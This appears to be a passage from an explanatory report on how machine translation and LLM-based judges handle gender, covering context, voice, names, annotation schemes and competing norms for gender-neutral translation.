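|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96–99% | 59–63% | 80–87% |
| Finnish | 97–98% | 53–75% | 88–89% |
| Hungarian | 96–99% | 61–76% | 84% |
| Persian | 98–99% | 54–68% | 53–54% |

The first two columns cover translations that gave the same gender to everyone whose gender was unspecified. With pronouns alone, GPT-4 was almost always right. With gendered nouns, it was right about half to three quarters of the time. Exact matching makes these scores too low, because "Ms Müller" counts as wrong if the reference has "Mrs Müller".

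A manual check of the Turkish errors found that, when alternatives were possible, GPT-4 was far more likely to leave an added gender in place than to change one the source stated. The last column shows the opposite risk. In many of those cases, the neutral version had needlessly changed a pronoun, as when "the man has something under his coat" became "the man has something under their coat". If such versions counted as correct, the neutral scores would be between 91% and 95% in all four languages.

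### What these products offer now

Google Translate gives feminine and masculine translations of some gender-neutral words, phrases and sentences, according to its help page. It does this for single words in several languages, but for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The page doesn't mention a neutral version. It also warns that users may see only one translation when others are possible, so a single result doesn't mean that the source specified gender.

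Google has since added AI-generated alternatives of another kind. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) announced that Translate would suggest different ways of saying something, explain when each is suitable and answer follow-up questions. The announcement concerns idioms and tone, not gender, although a user could presumably ask about gender.

General-purpose language models can supply gender-neutral versions, but how often they do depends on the language. In 2025, Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate 30 ambiguous sentences with "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender". It gave two to four versions per sentence on average. Neutral wording made up 54% of the versions in Dutch and 16% in German, but only 4% in Spanish and 1% in Greek. A user who wanted to leave the gender open in Greek would usually have had to write the neutral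 version themselves.

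## When is the source sentence itself not enough?

A Wikipedia article contains the sentence "The librarian is then run over by a car". It has no gender cue, so a judge comparing it with the Spanish *El bibliotecario es luego atropellado por un auto* should call the masculine unwarranted. But the previous sentence in the article is "Paul intervenes and overpowers him, but he wriggles free". The librarian is apparently the man who got away, so the masculine is right and the judge's verdict is wrong, even though the judge followed its rules.

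The judge in this case lacked a fact that appears elsewhere in the article. Sometimes, though, people have all the same facts and still disagree about how a translation should reflect them.

### Earlier sentences

The librarian example comes from the part of MT-GenEval that tests context, which has 1,100 sentences, half about women and half about men. Currey and colleagues selected sentences that mention one person by profession and don't reveal that person's gender. Annotators confirmed that at least one of the two preceding sentences reveals it. A judge that read only the sentence and perfectly followed Piergentili and colleagues' prompts would reject all 1,100 correct references along with the 1,100 deliberately wrong ones.

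An earlier sentence can also make a gender cue ambiguous. In "The nurse finished his work", the nurse seems to be a man. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, point out that if the sentence follows "The technician left early", "his" may refer to the technician. A judge that sees only the sentence about the nurse would accept a masculine translation of "nurse", although neither sentence states the nurse's gender.

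A judge given more text may not use it well. Zaranis and colleagues found that quality estimation metrics made many more errors about women when the cue was in the previous sentence, even though the metrics received that sentence. According to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), researchers had assumed without testing that a document-level input makes an evaluation document-level. In an experiment the paper cites, Mohammed and Niculae corrupted the context they gave to eleven translation models. Gains in document-level quality did not carry over to pronouns, which are among the most common gender cues.

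A single "she" in the surrounding text can establish that a feminine form is right, but the absence of such a pronoun from the previous two sentences doesn't prove that the document has no cue. It's unclear how often sentences need extra context. Kim (2025), in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, suggests that earlier estimates may be artefacts of the methods used, and finds that not all context affects human judgments.

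### The speaker and the picture

When someone says "I am happy", the cue to their gender may be in their voice. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines models that translate English speech into three Romance languages. The models often use "I" to link a gendered word to the speaker, then take the gender from the sound of the voice. They rely mainly on formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, and less on pitch. An evaluator who has only the transcript can't check that cue.

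However, a speaker's voice can mislead. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that models that captured vocal differences related to gender translated the speaker's gender more accurately, measured against the gender speakers had declared. The paper still doesn't necessarily recommend choosing gendered forms by voice, because the result may not match the speaker's identity.

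*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) proposes letting the user choose how the speaker's gender is translated. An automatic mode infers the gendered form from the audio, and two other modes fix it as masculine or feminine. The system averaged over 90% gender accuracy on MuST-SHE in Spanish and Italian, but the researchers acknowledge that vocal cues don't work for some speakers, including some transgender people and children. If a speaker selects the feminine mode, *contenta* is right for "happy" in "I am happy" however their voice sounds, so an evaluator needs to know the setting as well as the source sentence and its translation.

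Pictures raise a similar problem. A caption that mentions a nurse may accompany a photograph of a man, which would support the masculine *enfermero* if he is the nurse. But a photograph can't show how someone identifies. A hospital translating its own letters can do better by recording how each patient wishes to be addressed and giving that information to both the translation system and the judge.

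### Names as cues

The 2025 judge prompts exclude names as cues, so *profesora* counts as wrong for "Maria is a teacher", which many readers would find strange. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022), in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, hold instead that correct translation requires determining the gender of the name.

Names are also common enough to matter. Saunders and Olsen searched European Parliament proceedings for likely names and for pronouns such as "he" and "her". Their figures, corrected for false matches, imply that about 7% to 9% of the English sentences contain names, compared with 3.6% for the pronouns. When a sentence had a likely name and its translation had gendered words near the name, the English had no such pronoun more than 80% of the time. A name also refers to a particular person, so a translator can't defend using *profesor* for Maria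 as a masculine generic.

A name in the source sentence may not show a person's gender. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) note in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that parents tend to give the names Nicola and Andrea to boys in Italy but to girls in Germany. Translating "Andrea is a teacher" into Italian doesn't mean Andrea is a man, since an Italian text can be about a German woman. Even a full name may not be enough. Saunders and Olsen mention the actor Taylor Lautner, whose wife is also called Taylor Lautner.

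To measure how accurate guesses from names are, researchers have to ask the people concerned. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that did so with nearly 20,000 authors of social science articles. The tools it tested had overall error rates of 4.6% to 86%. That range includes tools that infer race as well as gender, so it doesn't show the error rate of the worst gender tool. The errors are also uneven. For example, a tool that treats every unfamiliar name as male is wrong about everyone with such a name who isn't a man.

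A judge that used names would also have to work out whom each name refers to. In "That was your father, Finn", Finn may be the father or the person listening. Saunders and Olsen checked samples of sentences with a likely name and no gendered pronoun. In at most 32% of them, the gendered words in the translation plausibly referred to the person named.

Ignoring names is therefore safer for a judge that must give a firm verdict, but it produces false alarms about people like Maria. The judge could instead separately report forms that only a name supports, so an editor who knows the person can check them. If nobody can check, whether a likely guess is good enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be decided from the text.

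### "His" for any employer

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* labels the sentence about an accused employer who has "to prove his innocence" as ambiguous, because "his" refers to any employer. The judge prompts list "he" and "him" as masculine cues without an exception for this generic use, so a judge that follows them literally would accept *un empresario acusado* (masculine) as correctly gendered, which is a mistake under the gold label. Some of the unwarranted forms that GPT-4o accepted may have come from sentences like this, but the published results don't separate them.

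Context can often show whether "his" is generic or refers to a particular man. "The employer must prove his innocence" could come from a law about employers in general or from a report on one man's trial.

The source sentence can't show how to translate an English masculine generic such as "all firemen". *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* concedes that such phrases aren't clear cases of ambiguity, but argues against carrying the masculine over because that would defeat the purpose of inclusive translation. The researchers searched for words such as "chairman" and "layman" to include in the ambiguous half of the test. Someone translating an old statute might reasonably prefer to keep its masculine wording as part of how the law was written.

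### Several people in one sentence

ConGA, the annotation guidelines of Rescigno and colleagues, gives each person in a sentence a number. The annotator first tags the English words for each person as feminine (F), masculine (M) or ambiguous (A). In the Italian translation, the annotator tags only words whose form shows gender. A script then compares the English and Italian tags for each person.

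In one example, a speaker named Lindsay Malloy says "They told Brendan that honesty would set him free", although they were convinced of his guilt. TowerInstruct's Italian translation uses the masculine forms *liberato* ("freed") for Brendan and *convinti* ("convinced") for "they".

| Person | English tag | Italian tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsay Malloy | A1 | None | Unmatched |
| "They" | A2 | M2 (*convinti*) | Bias |
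| Brendan | M3 | M3 (*liberato*) | Match |

A single label for this sentence, whether "correctly gendered" or "wrongly gendered", would be true of only one of the two masculine words.

Even one verdict per person can be too coarse. Another source sentence is about women who had to leave their jobs once they married because their husbands wouldn't let them work. TowerInstruct referred to these women first with the feminine *sposate* ("married") and then with the masculine pronoun *li* ("them"). Checking each word is the only way to find both the correct form and the error.

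The "unmatched" result, which covers people who appear in only one of the two sets of tags, is harder to interpret. TowerInstruct had 488 such cases. Some may reflect skilful neutral wording, while others may come from a pronoun that Italian normally omits or a mistranslation that left someone out. The count therefore doesn't measure how often a system successfully avoided gender.

In ConGA ("Contextual Gender Annotation"), the context is mostly the sentence itself. Annotators work sentence by sentence and tag "I" as ambiguous if nothing else in the sentence indicates gender. Under these rules, the librarian would be ambiguous too. Names are also ambiguous, except for the full name of a well-known public figure whose gender the annotator can verify outside the text.

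A single trained linguist annotated the data, and Rescigno and colleagues give no agreement figure, so it's unclear whether a second annotator would have assigned the same tags. Savoldi and colleagues do report agreement for mGeNTE, where two annotators marked the gendered words in the translations. Their Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of words both annotators marked divided by the total number of marks they made, was at least 0.92. This agreement shows only that people can find gendered words reliably, which is easier than deciding whom an English word refers to and whether the sentence reveals that person's gender.

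### When gender is the point

A translation of "Men tend to suffer from heart attacks at higher rates" has to specify men. But a judge that followed the prompts of Piergentili and colleagues would accept a translation that said "people", because those prompts never count neutral wording as wrong.

Such sentences are rare in the test data, making up fewer than 45 of about 1,500 per language. They may be far more common in medical research or reports on equal pay, so the rule could do more harm there.

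Sometimes a judge needs the surrounding text to tell whether gender matters. A gender-neutral translation of "She became president in 1990" may lose little in a company's history, but in an article about the first woman to hold the office, it loses the point of the story. With the surrounding text, a judge could check whether a reader of the translation would still understand why the writer included the sentence.

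### When neutral wording is costly

Neutral wording can also lose meaning or sound unnatural when gender isn't the point. The GeNTE survey is the best evidence on how Italian readers weigh these drawbacks. They preferred the neutral translation or found it equivalent to the gendered one in 79% of responses.

In April 2023, the researchers circulated the questionnaire by email and social media. They accepted 98 of 101 responses, from adults with good English and advanced or native Italian. Participants compared seven pairs of translations of sentences from EU administrative and legal documents. Each pair contained a gendered translation and a linguist's neutral version.

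Participants seemed to mind length less than lost meaning or a changed tone. They still found longer neutral versions largely acceptable, even when these changed the sentence structure. They also favoured neutral language more in formal situations, which supports its use in parliamentary text like GeNTE's more than in film dialogue.

The sample was not representative. Of the 98 participants, 57 described themselves as women, and most had a master's degree. The researchers acknowledge that the survey may have attracted people interested in the topic. A professional wrote the neutral wording that participants saw, so the results don't show how they would react to a machine's clumsy paraphrase.

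An automatic judge can't yet reliably account for these drawbacks. Piergentili and colleagues left acceptability out of their evaluation, partly because they lacked the detailed human annotations needed to validate such a judge.

### What facts can settle and what needs a norm

If a document never indicates the gender of "the citizens" it mentions, reading more of it won't help. The verdict on a Spanish translation then depends on which norm the evaluator follows. The table applies four positions to this case.

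| Position | *los ciudadanos* (masculine) | *las ciudadanas* (feminine) | *la ciudadanía* (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piergentili and colleagues | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Jang and colleagues | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Rescigno and colleagues | Acceptable, but counted as bias | Acceptable, but counted as bias | No bias |
| Mendívil Giró | Correct | Adds that they are women | Correct but unnecessary |

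If an earlier sentence showed that the citizens were all women, *las ciudadanas* would be acceptable under all four positions. Without that information, the positions differ on whether it is acceptable.

Jang and colleagues' prompt lets the judge prefer the gender-neutral version if it is the most natural, as long as this doesn't lower the score of the other two. Saunders and Olsen would rather not have the system choose. They suggest that inclusive translation may require several versions, or a way for users to set their preferences.

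Whether added gender counts as an error can change a system's score more than the choice of system does. ConGA's published counts for TowerInstruct include 277 people whose gender in the Italian matched the English, 250 who were ambiguous in English but gendered in Italian, and 8 who were given the opposite gender. TowerInstruct was right about 52% of these people if added gender counts as an error, and 98.5% if it doesn't. For mBART, an older translation model, the figures are 48% and 95%.

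Rescigno and colleagues don't apply their own norm consistently, because the added genders lower their precision scores. This is one reason TowerInstruct's precision for masculine forms was only 31.8%.

They object mainly to the imbalance, since 215 of the 250 genders that TowerInstruct added were masculine. A system that added masculine and feminine forms equally often would avoid this objection, but under the norm of gender-neutral translation, every gender it added would still be wrong.
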